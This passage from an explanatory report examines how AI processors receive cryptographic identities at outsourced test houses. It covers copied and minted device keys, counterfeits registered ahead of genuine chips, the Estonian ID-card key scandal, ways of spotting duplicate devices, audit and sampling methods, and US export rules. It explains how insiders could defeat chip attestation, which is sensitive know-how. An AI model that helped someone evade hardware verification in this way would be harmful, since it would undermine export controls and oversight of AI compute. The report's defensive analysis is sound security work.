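2. The chip generates a temporary key pair. It uses its answer to the challenge, R, to mask the public key Q and a hash of Q, then sends (Q, H(Q)) ⊕ R. The symbol ⊕ means that the chip flips each bit of the message wherever R has a 1.
3. The tester passes this to the HSM, which stops the timer and rejects the chip if the reply took too long.
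4. The HSM removes the mask with its own copy of R and checks that the hash matches Q.
5. The HSM sends a public key of its own. It and the chip can now calculate the same secret key, which the tester doesn't know, and use it to encrypt whatever the chip needs to receive.

The protocol assumes that the foundry can read the entire circuit design, so nothing in the response generator is secret. Its security depends instead on a time limit that a program imitating the circuit should be too slow to meet. There are about 10^48 possible 160-bit challenges, far too many for anyone to store the answers in advance. But the time limit has to allow for the tester's own delay, and a longer limit also gives an imitation more time.

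The designer calculates the answers before any chip exists, so every die of the design must give the same answer to the same challenge. The protocol can therefore distinguish a die from a computer program, but not an ordered die from a surplus one or a good die from a reject. Sami and colleagues reply that the HSM authorises only a certain number of chips, but this quota doesn't solve the problem of a site that misreports its yield.

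*The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities* is much more pessimistic. It argues that loading secrets at an untrusted test site, perhaps with a colluding foundry, allows attacks that existing threat models don't cover, and that existing defences based on authentication or on disguising the circuit are inadequate. It appeared in June 2021, six months before *POCA*, so it criticises the earlier methods and does not test *POCA*'s. Both papers find a gap in the earlier methods, which *POCA* claims to close.

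Later work hasn't settled the question. In 2023, *PROTECTS* repeated that existing methods fall short when both the foundry and the test site are untrustworthy, but its abstract doesn't name *POCA*. Sami and colleagues still used the protocol in 2024 as the basis of a larger security block. An independent attack on a real chip with the protocol built in would be better evidence than either side's analysis.

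Other researchers avoid the untrusted test site. In *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a proposal for packages made from several dies, the packaging plant sends the finished parts back to a trusted company, which tests them and loads their secrets. That company must then own testers or rent time on them, which is the expense that outsourcing was meant to avoid. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) argue in *AuthenTree* that relying on one trusted company creates a single point of failure, so they spread the checking over several dies in the package. They report that this adds as little as 0.48 per cent to the area and less than a millionth of a second of delay. But the dies can only check each other against reference data recorded earlier, so the designer still has to trust whoever first connected each die to a tester.

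## How two chips could end up with the same identity

An insider who copies a device key doesn't need a new signature from the provisioning server, because the genuine chip's certificate also works for the copy. A signing quota therefore doesn't prevent the copying, and the server's log looks normal. The copy may not appear in the enrollment records either, so the designer may be unable to detect it until both devices are in use.

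### What a copy can fool

The device ID is the easiest part to copy. Anyone can read it from a genuine chip, and someone who controls the test program can write it into another chip whose ID fuses are blank. The second chip would pass an inspection that compares the chips in a data centre with a list of IDs, but it would fail a cryptographic challenge based on the registry because its device key is different.

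A copy of the device key is much more useful because it comes with a valid certificate, matches a genuine registry entry and can be used to answer new challenges correctly. To derive the same key, a second OpenTitan chip would need the same root key, device ID and fuse settings, among other inputs. An insider who knows the inputs can instead calculate the key on an ordinary server. The server can then sign attestation reports stating that it runs whatever software the verifier expects, on a processor it doesn't have.

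An insider can also register a false chip under a genuine chip's ID before the genuine chip is registered. The registry then links the ID to the false chip's public key, so the false chip passes a check against the registry and the genuine one fails. The buyer of the genuine chip has reason to complain only if somebody checks that chip.

| Check | Same ID, different key | Same key | False chip registered first |
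|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's list of IDs | Copy passes | Copy passes if it is a chip that reports the same ID | False chip passes |
| Certificate and challenge | Copy passes only if the server certified its key | Copy passes | False chip passes if it has a certificate |
| Registry lookup and challenge | Copy fails | Copy passes | False chip passes, genuine chip fails |

### Keys that a machine keeps or loads twice

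If a machine outside the chip makes the device key, at least one copy exists outside the chip for a time. The machine should delete it, but neither the chip nor its certificate contains evidence of the deletion. Copies can survive in the tester's memory, in a detailed log that an engineer switched on to investigate a fault, or in a nightly backup, and an insider only has to save one of them.

The same key can also reach two chips by accident. Suppose a script reads a file of 1,000 keys, sends one to each chip in turn and saves its place after every 50 chips. It crashes after chip 437. When the operator restarts it, the script returns to the last saved place and sends keys 401 to 437 to the next 37 chips. All of these chips pass their tests. Restoring a key server from a backup or copying one key file to two testers can have the same effect.

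The script can avoid giving two chips the same key by marking each key as used before sending it. A crash then wastes a key instead of repeating one. Encrypting each key for one particular chip also helps, since a second chip can't decrypt the stored message. But the server could still encrypt the same key again for another chip.

The 37 keys repeated by this accident are consecutive and follow a restart. The designer's search for duplicate public keys should find all of them when the records arrive. If an insider instead loads a saved key onto a computer and never enrolls the copy, the search finds no duplicate because the registry contains a single entry for that key, which is correct.

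### What remains when the chip makes its own key

If the chip makes its own key and never reveals it, no outside machine can keep the key or load it into a second chip. An insider can still copy the device ID or register a false chip first, because neither requires the genuine chip's secret key. The designer also has to trust the firmware that makes the key. If the tester loads that firmware and the chip doesn't check it properly, an altered version could send the key out or choose one that the insider can predict, and the public key would look normal in either case.

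A poor random number generator can give two chips the same key without anyone cheating. If the generator has only 2^32 possible results, the expected number of matching pairs among n chips is about n²/(2 × 2^32). For 100,000 chips, that is about 1.2 pairs, compared with about 10^−29 if the generator has 2^128 possible results.

Out of 2 million Citizen Digital Certificates, an official Taiwanese smart card, 104 had identical keys, according to ERR News' *Rebuttal*, a defence of the Estonian identity card. SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, a website about research on the Taiwanese cards, attributes the failure to physical faults in the random number generator. According to the same website, Taiwan introduced the affected generation of cards around 2006 or 2007.

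Two keys can also be partly the same. A public key for RSA, a common signature method, contains a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. If two chips generate one prime in common, their moduli still differ, so a search for duplicate keys misses them. But the greatest common divisor of the two moduli is the shared prime. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. Anyone who has both public keys can therefore calculate both private keys.

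Researchers ran this test on Taiwan's newer, longer keys and found no repeated factors, though SmartFacts cautions that this doesn't show the keys are secure. A designer that uses RSA should run the test across its whole registry. Keys for ECDSA, the older of Caliptra's two signature methods, have no prime factors to compare.

### A counterfeit that registers first

CITADEL, the design in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, is meant to stop a test site from registering a counterfeit under an ID it has overheard. It works as follows:

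1. The new chip starts up inside an HSM, which gives it a key for encrypting messages to the registry.
2. The chip collects responses from PUFs in several of its circuit blocks, combines them and hashes the result: ID = SHA-256(PUF₀ ⊕ PUF₁ ⊕ …).
3. The chip encrypts the ID and its life-cycle state and sends them to the registry.
4. The registry refuses the ID if it already has an entry for it. Otherwise, it records the chip and refuses any later registration under that ID.

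Without the encryption, the site could read the ID in step 3, hold back the message and register the counterfeit. The registry would then accept the counterfeit and refuse the genuine chip. The rule in step 4 prevents two chips from sharing an entry, but the entry goes to whichever arrives first.

The PUFs make it hard to build a second chip that generates the same ID. But they don't help the registry in step 4, because it has no earlier record of the chip and can't distinguish a hash of PUF responses from any other 256-bit number. A counterfeit could store the ID and repeat it. The HSM therefore has to keep the ID secret until the genuine chip has registered, so that a counterfeit can't register first.

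CITADEL assumes that an attacker can destroy the HSM but can't corrupt it, as with a cash machine. That is a strong assumption, because the HSM is in the attacker's building. The HSM also receives the key that authorises the chip's next life-cycle state, so an insider who corrupted it could probably read the ID, register a counterfeit and move the counterfeit to the next state. Even an uncorrupted HSM might accept a counterfeit chip that someone placed inside it, since the listed steps don't include a test of whether the chip is genuine.

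The paper measures CITADEL's area, power and delay, but not its resistance to attack. CITADEL increased the area of three small test chips by 10.5 to 17.5 per cent. Its central part takes up about 0.76 square millimetres in an old 45-nanometre process. That is about a thousandth of the area of an 8-square-centimetre AI processor, so size is not a serious objection.

Some chips can't keep their IDs secret. OpenTitan's, for example, are always readable through JTAG. It would be better for the registry to require an authentication code made from the die's own secret, as OpenTitan's appliance does before signing, because intercepting the ID would then be useless.

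### The Estonian identity cards

In Estonia, a manufacturer put the same keys into different people's identity cards. The card's chip contains two private keys, one for logging in to online services and one for legally binding signatures (*Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card*, University of Tartu, 2020). Cardholders can also vote in national elections with the card. The state's contract with Gemalto, the company in the SIM card case, required the chip to make the keys itself and never release them.

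According to ERR News, an Estonian representative had earlier assured the public that the technology made it impossible for the state to record people's private keys. The representative also rejected letting citizens make their own keys, because the keys would then have been on a computer whose security nobody could verify.

Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, analysed the cards' certificates, which Estonia kept in a public repository and which contain the cards' public keys. He found that Gemalto had made some private keys on a computer outside the chip. In several cases, it had loaded copies of one private key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other.

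A separate manufacturing fault had put corrupted RSA moduli in some certificates. A corrupted modulus is usually no longer the product of two large primes and is sometimes easy to factor. In one case, factoring the modulus revealed the full private key.

A poor random number generator can also produce matching keys, so the matches alone didn't prove that the keys came from outside the card. The primes gave stronger evidence. To find primes quickly, a smart card tests only some of the possible numbers. Ansper (2017), of the Estonian company Cybernetica, explained that the way a card chooses these numbers is characteristic of it, and that tests on the public moduli can identify the card. Švenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, describes biases that are small but enough to attribute a public key to a particular software library.

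A small bias can be strong evidence when it appears across many keys. Suppose a property appears in half of the moduli generated by a card's own method and 70 per cent of those generated by the manufacturer's software. A single key with the property is weak evidence. But among 1,000 keys, the card's method should produce about 500 with the property, typically varying by about 16. If 700 had it, the card could not plausibly have made them all.

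Parsovs told Estonia's Information System Authority about his findings in February 2017, but it did not take him at his word, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. That summer, Czech researchers found an unrelated flaw in the chip of Estonia's newer cards. The authority asked Cybernetica to check Parsovs's claim only after dealing with that flaw. Cybernetica found 74,581 cards with keys from outside the chip, and the authorities announced this in May 2018, about 15 months after Parsovs's warning.

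Some press reports gave much higher numbers. For example, ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* mentions more than 700,000 cards, apparently because it mixed up the two flaws.

According to the official ID.ee notice *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the faulty keys date from renewals at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. The practice therefore went on for more than four years before the warning and apparently continued for months after it. Postimees reported that it seemed to have stopped after 2014, which doesn't fit the notice's dates. Cards renewed from home computers were not affected, which suggests that the fault was in the system at the service points.

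The service points belonged to the Police and Border Guard Board, but Gemalto had set up the machines. An internal audit found that the board did not know where the keys came from. The board was the customer and missed this in its own offices, so a chip designer could easily miss it at a test house on another continent.

Ansper told Postimees that Gemalto probably wanted to save time, because a card can take minutes or longer to make its keys. The board's deputy head, Krista Aas, said Cybernetica's analysis showed the breach could only have been deliberate. Both may be right, since Gemalto could have taken a shortcut deliberately without trying to steal keys. The authorities knew of no misuse, but Ansper doubted that even a very thorough investigation could establish whether anyone had stolen keys.

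In September 2018 the police demanded a penalty of 152 million euros. Gemalto said it was surprised that the police had broken off settlement talks. It denied breaching the contract and filed its own case, according to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*. The dispute was still in court in 2020.

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Harrik covered for the Estonian outlet Novaator, Parsovs found that security audits had missed the practice for five years. Margus Arm of the Information System Authority replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements, so it can't find a problem if the requirements are faulty. His explanation doesn't fit this case, because the requirement to generate the keys inside the chip was sound and Gemalto's process didn't meet it.

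Parsovs said that, as far as he knew, nothing fundamental had changed in production to prevent a repeat. He would prefer a system that is secure even if the manufacturer is malicious, perhaps using threshold cryptography, in which several devices each hold part of a key and must cooperate to sign. He thought this approach needed much more research. Estonia's Smart-ID service already divides keys between a user's device and an HSM on a server. If an AI chip and the designer's server shared a key in this way, a thief with the chip's part would still need the server for every signature, and the server could limit how often it signed. But the chip could not prove its identity while disconnected from the server.

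Estonia still relies on the manufacturer to personalise its cards. The newest generation comes from Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019. Thales' *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe* describes an eight-year contract that includes personalisation.

Designers of AI chips may not be able to repeat Cybernetica's test. An ECDSA private key is a random number within a certain range, so a key from good software looks the same as one from a good chip. Repeated keys might be the only sign that software generated them, and in Estonia, Parsovs found only several cases among tens of thousands of affected cards. Outsiders also can't search a designer's private registry the way he could search a public repository.

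### Recognising two devices in the field

If the records show nothing wrong, the designer has to look for copies among the devices that check in after sale. Suppose two devices share a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of checking in in any month, independently of the other. The chance that both check in at least once within a year is (1 − 0.9^12)², or about 51 per cent. It is about 22 per cent after six months and 85 per cent after two years.

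However, the designer sees only that one identity has checked in at least twice, as it would with a single chip. The designer needs something else to tell the two devices apart.

Location could reveal that two chips share an identity. If an identity checks in from Frankfurt and three hours later from Singapore, about 10,000 kilometres away, no aircraft could have moved a single chip in time. But two checks are unlikely to fall so close together when devices check in rarely. Each device checks in about 1.2 times a year, or 0.1 times a month, so the chance that the other checks in within a day before or after it is about 0.1 × 2/30, or 0.7 per cent. The designer would therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance a year of seeing two checks that close together. With daily checks, it would see them almost immediately.

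If the designer suspects a copy, it can challenge both network addresses at the same time from servers near each one. A correct answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the challenge. If the servers are 10,000 kilometres apart and both receive correct answers within that time, one device can't have sent both.

A changing value works even with rare checks:

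1. At each check-in, the registry sends the device a new random number to store.
2. At its next check-in, the device has to return that number, signed with its device key.
3. If it returns an older number, another device has probably checked in under the same identity since then.

The designer would then detect the conflict as soon as both devices had checked in, so the 51 per cent would become the actual chance of detection within a year. The registry should also accept the previous number until the device confirms that it has stored the new one, or a lost connection will look like a copied chip. The chip also needs protected, rewritable memory, because fuses would soon run out.

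Someone who controls both devices can defeat this method by passing the latest number between them, but a thief who copied a stranger's chip can't easily do that.

None of these methods works if one device never checks in, as when a smuggler hides the genuine chip and uses a computer with its key to answer every check. The designer would see one identity and nothing unusual. To force the hidden chip to check in, the designer would have to make chips stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly received permission from the registry. That permission would also have to depend on something that the computer with the copied key couldn't pass on.

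### Which copy to revoke

If two chips have the same device ID but different keys, the designer can revoke the certificate for the false chip's key without revoking the genuine chip's certificate. If the false chip registered first, the designer also has to replace its registry entry with the genuine chip's. In both cases, the designer first needs evidence of which chip is genuine, and the order of registration isn't enough.

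If the two devices share a key, they also share a certificate, so revoking it disables both. The designer can suspend the identity while it investigates, but a thief with a stolen key could create a conflict in order to shut down the genuine owner's chip. The designer may therefore want to keep accepting the identity for ordinary use and refuse it only for sensitive purposes, such as proving a location.

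The best evidence comes from the physical devices. The designer can ask each owner to present theirs, which would expose a computer that has only the key. If both owners have real chips, the designer can read the chips' fuses and compare the leakage currents with the measurements in the original test log. Shipping records may also show which owner bought the chip, although the owner of a genuine chip may not be its original buyer.

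Once the designer has identified the genuine chip, it can give that chip a new key and certificate, then permanently revoke the old one. Caliptra makes this possible by reserving fuses for the owner's random values.

Sometimes the designer knows that someone could have kept the keys, but not whether anyone did. Estonia, in this position, revoked the certificates of all the affected cards that were still valid, about 12,500. It replaced cards under warranty if they had more than three months left, according to ID.ee. Replacing 12,500 AI processors at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $375 million, so a designer has a strong reason to build a way of changing the key into the chip before selling any.

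## Auditing a test house

Security audits missed Estonia's improperly made keys for five years, although the contract clearly required the card's chip to make them. A chip designer that relies on a contract and audits could miss similar violations at its test house. Some test houses hold a security certificate, which is evidence that they have sound procedures. To find out whether anyone has forged an identity, the designer also has to inspect its own programs, chips and records.

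### Common Criteria site certificates

ASE and UTAC follow Common Criteria, a scheme mainly for evaluating products. A product's security also depends on the plants that make it, so a plant can get its own certificate, which evaluators of several products can then rely on. The plant first writes a site security target, which sets out what the plant protects, the threats it expects and its defences. A laboratory then evaluates the site, and a government agency issues the certificate. For its Singapore test plant, UTAC names SERMA Safety & Security as the laboratory and ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, as the certifier.

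Both ASE and UTAC give their level as EAL6, the second highest of seven evaluation assurance levels. For a site, the level covers only the site security target and the rules for a product's life cycle. It doesn't mean anyone has examined the circuits of the chips tested there. The evaluators do assume a capable attacker, with what Hsu calls "high attack potential".

The table lists the main life-cycle requirements.

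| Requirement | What evaluators examine | Why it matters for chip identity |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_CMC.5 | How the site identifies, accepts and changes controlled items | Covers new revisions of test programs |
| ALC_CMS.5 | Which items are under that control, including tools | The fuse writer and its scripts should be among them |
| ALC_DVS.2 | Physical, staff and computer security, and why it is sufficient | Limits access to testers, servers and scrap |
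| ALC_LCD.1 | The defined steps that a product goes through | Should include each step that writes an identity |
| ALC_DEL.1 | Delivery to the final customer | Makes it harder to swap chips in transit |

UTAC leaves delivery out of its evaluation. It treats its shipments as internal because the chips go back to its direct customer. ASE includes delivery and uses a dedicated truck with satellite tracking.

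ALC_DVS.2 requires sufficient security but doesn't specify which locks, cameras or firewalls a site needs. The *Minimum Site Security Requirements*, guidance from European certification bodies, gives evaluators a common baseline for such measures. UTAC's test plant followed version 3.0, from February 2020. UTAC has full-height turnstiles with card readers for entry and exit. ASE divides its site into up to three access levels and keeps its production network separate from its office network. It also holds an internal audit every year and checks sensitive processes more often.

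ASE's site security target dates from December 2023 and covers both wafer sort and final test. UTAC (2025) is newer and cites version 3.1 of the minimum requirements, but it covers a different plant, which only adds solder bumps to wafers. Its description of the work still mentions wafer sort and a server for chip serial numbers, apparently because UTAC reused text from the test plant's document, but its list of assets no longer includes test programs or personalisation data. A designer should therefore check the exact scope of a certificate before relying on it.

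None of the three documents mentions AI processors. UTAC's test plant handles secure and ordinary chips in the same building, so a certified plant could test an AI processor without applying the certified procedures to it. It is unclear whether any site that tests AI chips holds a certificate for that work. A designer can find out whether its own chips are covered by asking the test house for the certificate and its scope.

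### What a certificate leaves out

Both ASE and UTAC have measures to protect their machines but don't count their integrity as an asset, and UTAC repeated this exclusion in 2025. The exclusion covers the testers, so a designer can't assume that the evaluators checked them for altered software.

A site security target also contains assumptions, which are conditions the customer has to meet. Hsu makes the client responsible for labelling every item correctly and for transferring test data securely into ASE's network. If someone alters a test program before it reaches that network, ASE can follow all its procedures and still run the altered version.

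Hsu also assumes that the chips' "self-protecting features" are fully operational and that no sequence of commands can change their configuration. This is reasonable for a smart-card chip that arrives with its protections switched on, but not for a blank AI processor, because the test house's job includes sending commands that permanently change the processor's configuration. A certificate for testing such processors would need another assumption, or extra controls on the tester.

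One threat Hsu considers is a well-equipped thief who steals chips at a particular stage of testing or personalisation to clone them or introduce forged ones. Hsu accepts that ordinary security may not stop such a thief and suggests registering each product so that the client can block stolen ones. But an employee who creates an unauthorised identity during a normal shift doesn't have to break in or steal a registered chip.

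Even a certificate without these gaps would be evidence only about the site's general procedures, so a designer would still have to check whether staff followed them for the designer's own lots.

### An audit in order

Auditors should first collect the evidence that is easiest to change, so they should collect files before they read fuses. Rejected chips are an exception: auditors examine them last, but the designer should stop the site from destroying them before the audit begins. The designer should also choose the lots to audit itself, after the site has finished them, and give the site little notice.

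1. **Freeze the program versions.** The auditors copy the programs from the release server, every tester and the backups, together with the logs and lists of user rights. They block changes while they work, so that nobody can restore one tester's files while they are copying another's. They calculate the hashes in front of the site's staff to avoid a later dispute about what they copied.
2. **Compare the programs with the designer's.** The reference hashes should come from the designer's own premises. The copied files show only which programs were on the machines that day, so the auditors also check the revision named in each tester log against the revisions allowed on that date. If revision 14 was current and a tester ran revision 12 one night, the site has to explain why, even if revision 12 has a valid signature.
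3. **Read fuses from shipped parts.** The parts should come from board factories or customers, because staff at the test house could pick out good ones. On its own equipment, the designer checks the settings, locks and life-cycle state. It also challenges each chip and compares its public key with the registry.
4. **Reconcile the counts.** The auditors start with the foundry's count of wafers and finish with the number of chips that the board factory received. They include the lots that the site tested just before and after the chosen ones, because an insider could cover a shortage in one lot with chips from another.
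5. **Review access to the provisioning server.** The auditors look at logins, changes to signing quotas and restored backups, then compare them with staff lists and door records. Suppose an administrator's account raised a quota at 3 a.m. from a terminal inside the building, but the administrator's card had left through the turnstile at 6 p.m. Someone else probably used the account.
6. **Trace the scrap in both directions.** The auditors choose some rejects from the log and look for them in the bags. They then take other rejects from the bags and look for them in the log. The first search finds missing chips, and the second can find a chip that someone put in a bag to make the count come out right.

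Most of this work is cheap compared with the chips. Reading fuses doesn't damage a chip, so the designer can still sell it. Reading 1,000 chips at an assumed one minute each would take about 17 hours on one tester. Photographing a chip's circuits layer by layer destroys it, so examining 100 processors this way would cost 3 million dollars in chips alone, at the earlier assumed price of 30,000 dollars each.

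If governments use the chips to verify an international agreement, they may not trust the designer's auditors either. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers FlexHEG, a proposal to give AI chips a secure processor that can enforce rules or prove how the chip has been used. They want someone other than the manufacturer to test these processors, ideally an international body, several governments or both. Each major bloc would have representatives at every production facility, for example one at any given time. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, so three blocs would need about 13 people per facility.

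Aarne and Petrie also suggest sending the secure processors from each production line to randomly chosen test houses. This would make collusion harder, because a foundry employee who added a surplus wafer couldn't know which test house would receive it. But several sites would then need the same test programs and a provisioning server, which would give more people a chance to misuse them. Random assignment makes the most sense if the designer controls all the servers and compares their records.

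### How many chips to check

Suppose auditors check a randomly chosen fraction p of the shipped chips, and n of the shipped chips are bad. If the auditors recognise every bad chip they check, each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Share of chips checked | 1 bad chip | 10 bad chips | 100 bad chips | 500 bad chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
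| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

The percentages are the chance that the auditors miss every bad chip. Auditors who check 1 per cent of the chips have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one only if the shipment contains about 300 or more. If it contains only 10, they would have to check about 26 per cent of the shipment for the same chance.

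Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in 1,000. The probability that this sample contains at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Their footnote mistakenly gives this as the probability that it contains none, but their conclusion is still correct. With 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent, and the chance that all escape is 37 per cent.

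Whether such a sample is large enough depends on how many compromised chips a cheater needs. Aarne and Petrie expect that breaking rules on AI development would require many compromised chips, which sampling is good at finding. A few might be enough to break rules on how people use or modify a finished model, and one might be enough to steal a model. A sample of one in 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single chip.

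The check may also be unreliable. If an auditor tests a fraction p of a shipment containing n bad chips, and the test recognises a bad chip with probability d, the chance of missing all the bad chips is (1 − pd)^n. For example, testing 1 per cent of a shipment with 100 bad chips misses them all 37 per cent of the time if the test recognises every bad chip it is used on, and 61 per cent of the time if it recognises half of them.

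### Why sampling can't find a well-formed minted identity

If an insider puts a working die from the scrap through the approved test program, its fuses, key and certificate will all be in order. An auditor who examines only the chip will find nothing wrong, so d, the chance of detection per chip checked, is zero. The chance of escaping detection over n checks is (1 − 0)^n, which is 1 even if the auditor checks every chip in the shipment.

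If the insider carries the minted chip out of the building and sells it privately, it won't be in a sample from the designer's customers. More detailed physical tests don't solve this either. The imaging that Aarne and Petrie propose could reveal a changed circuit, but a minted chip from the designer's own wafers has the correct circuits.

To find minted chips, the designer looks for mismatches between records, such as a signature for a die that failed wafer sort. The designer can compare every chip's records by computer instead of sampling them, and one mismatch among 100,000 chips is enough to start an investigation.

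The comparison could miss an identity minted with the ID of a die that broke during packaging, so the auditors would also have to look for the broken die among the rejects. If they look for only some of the rejects, the sampling formula applies again. If 10 rejects are missing and the auditors check a random 10 per cent of those listed, they have a 35 per cent chance of asking for none of the missing ones. The designer should therefore have the site account for every reject when an identity could be worth tens of thousands of dollars.

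### Approved test houses under US export rules

The US government keeps a list of "approved" test houses, but approval has little to do with chip identity. It comes from *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025.

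BIS wanted to stop customers from using false descriptions to get restricted AI chips made. A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be, and its contract may forbid it from analysing the design. A customer could also order a die just below the size that raises suspicion, then pay a test house to package it into a more powerful product.

Under the rule, foundries and test houses have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, this applies to chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes. The companies can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

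- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains.
- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- An approved test house packages the chip and verifies that the finished product has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.

BIS chose the transistor count because the foundry and the test house can verify it by communicating, whereas performance is harder to judge from a design file. The test house therefore vouches for a property of the product that is the same in a genuine chip and a minted one. The count doesn't show how many chips the site made or which keys they contain.

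In effect, the approved test house confirms that a chip is too small to count as a restricted AI processor. The large processors that registries and location checks are meant to cover have too many transistors to use this route. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 billion.

A company applies to BIS for approval, and a government committee decides. The list in BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025), as of June 2025, includes Amkor, ASE and Powertech, but not KYEC, which reportedly tests chips for Nvidia. This does not necessarily prevent KYEC from testing Nvidia's AI processors, because the list matters only for chips below the transistor limit. By November 2026 there were 24 approved companies, six of them South Korean, according to 이.

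The scheme still stands in December 2026, but fewer designers can use it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, gives designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Verification by a foundry or an approved test house is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or one of the listed countries of concern, which include China and Russia. These designers can use only the route for approved or authorised designers. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and splitting AI chips into parts below the transistor limit.

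An approved test house can still verify the count for designers elsewhere. The rules may change again, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The conditions for authorised designers are also due to tighten. In April 2026, BIS moved a deadline for them from 13 April to 31 December in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After 31 December, designers that have applied for approval may count as authorised for 180 days.

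BIS could use the list to improve control of chip identities, for example by requiring approved companies to report how many they issued for each lot. It would first have to extend the scheme to large AI processors, which are now outside the test-house route.

### Prosecuted insiders

Courts have punished chip industry insiders for stealing information. On 30 July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees convicted in a trade secret case, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). The case concerned leaks from a foundry, not forged chip identities at a test house.

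No well-known prosecution has charged a test-house employee with minting or copying a chip's identity. The Super Micro indictment concerns the alleged diversion of processors after manufacture. Estonia's dispute with Gemalto involved copied keys, but the police sought a contractual penalty, and the authorities knew of no misuse.

The lack of a famous case is weak evidence that such fraud is rare. A minted chip doesn't take the identity of anyone else's chip, so no owner has a reason to complain. A test house that discovers the fraud may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because its other customers would learn from a trial that their chips might be affected. Prosecutors could charge the employee with theft of the scrapped dies, and the identities might then never appear in the court record.
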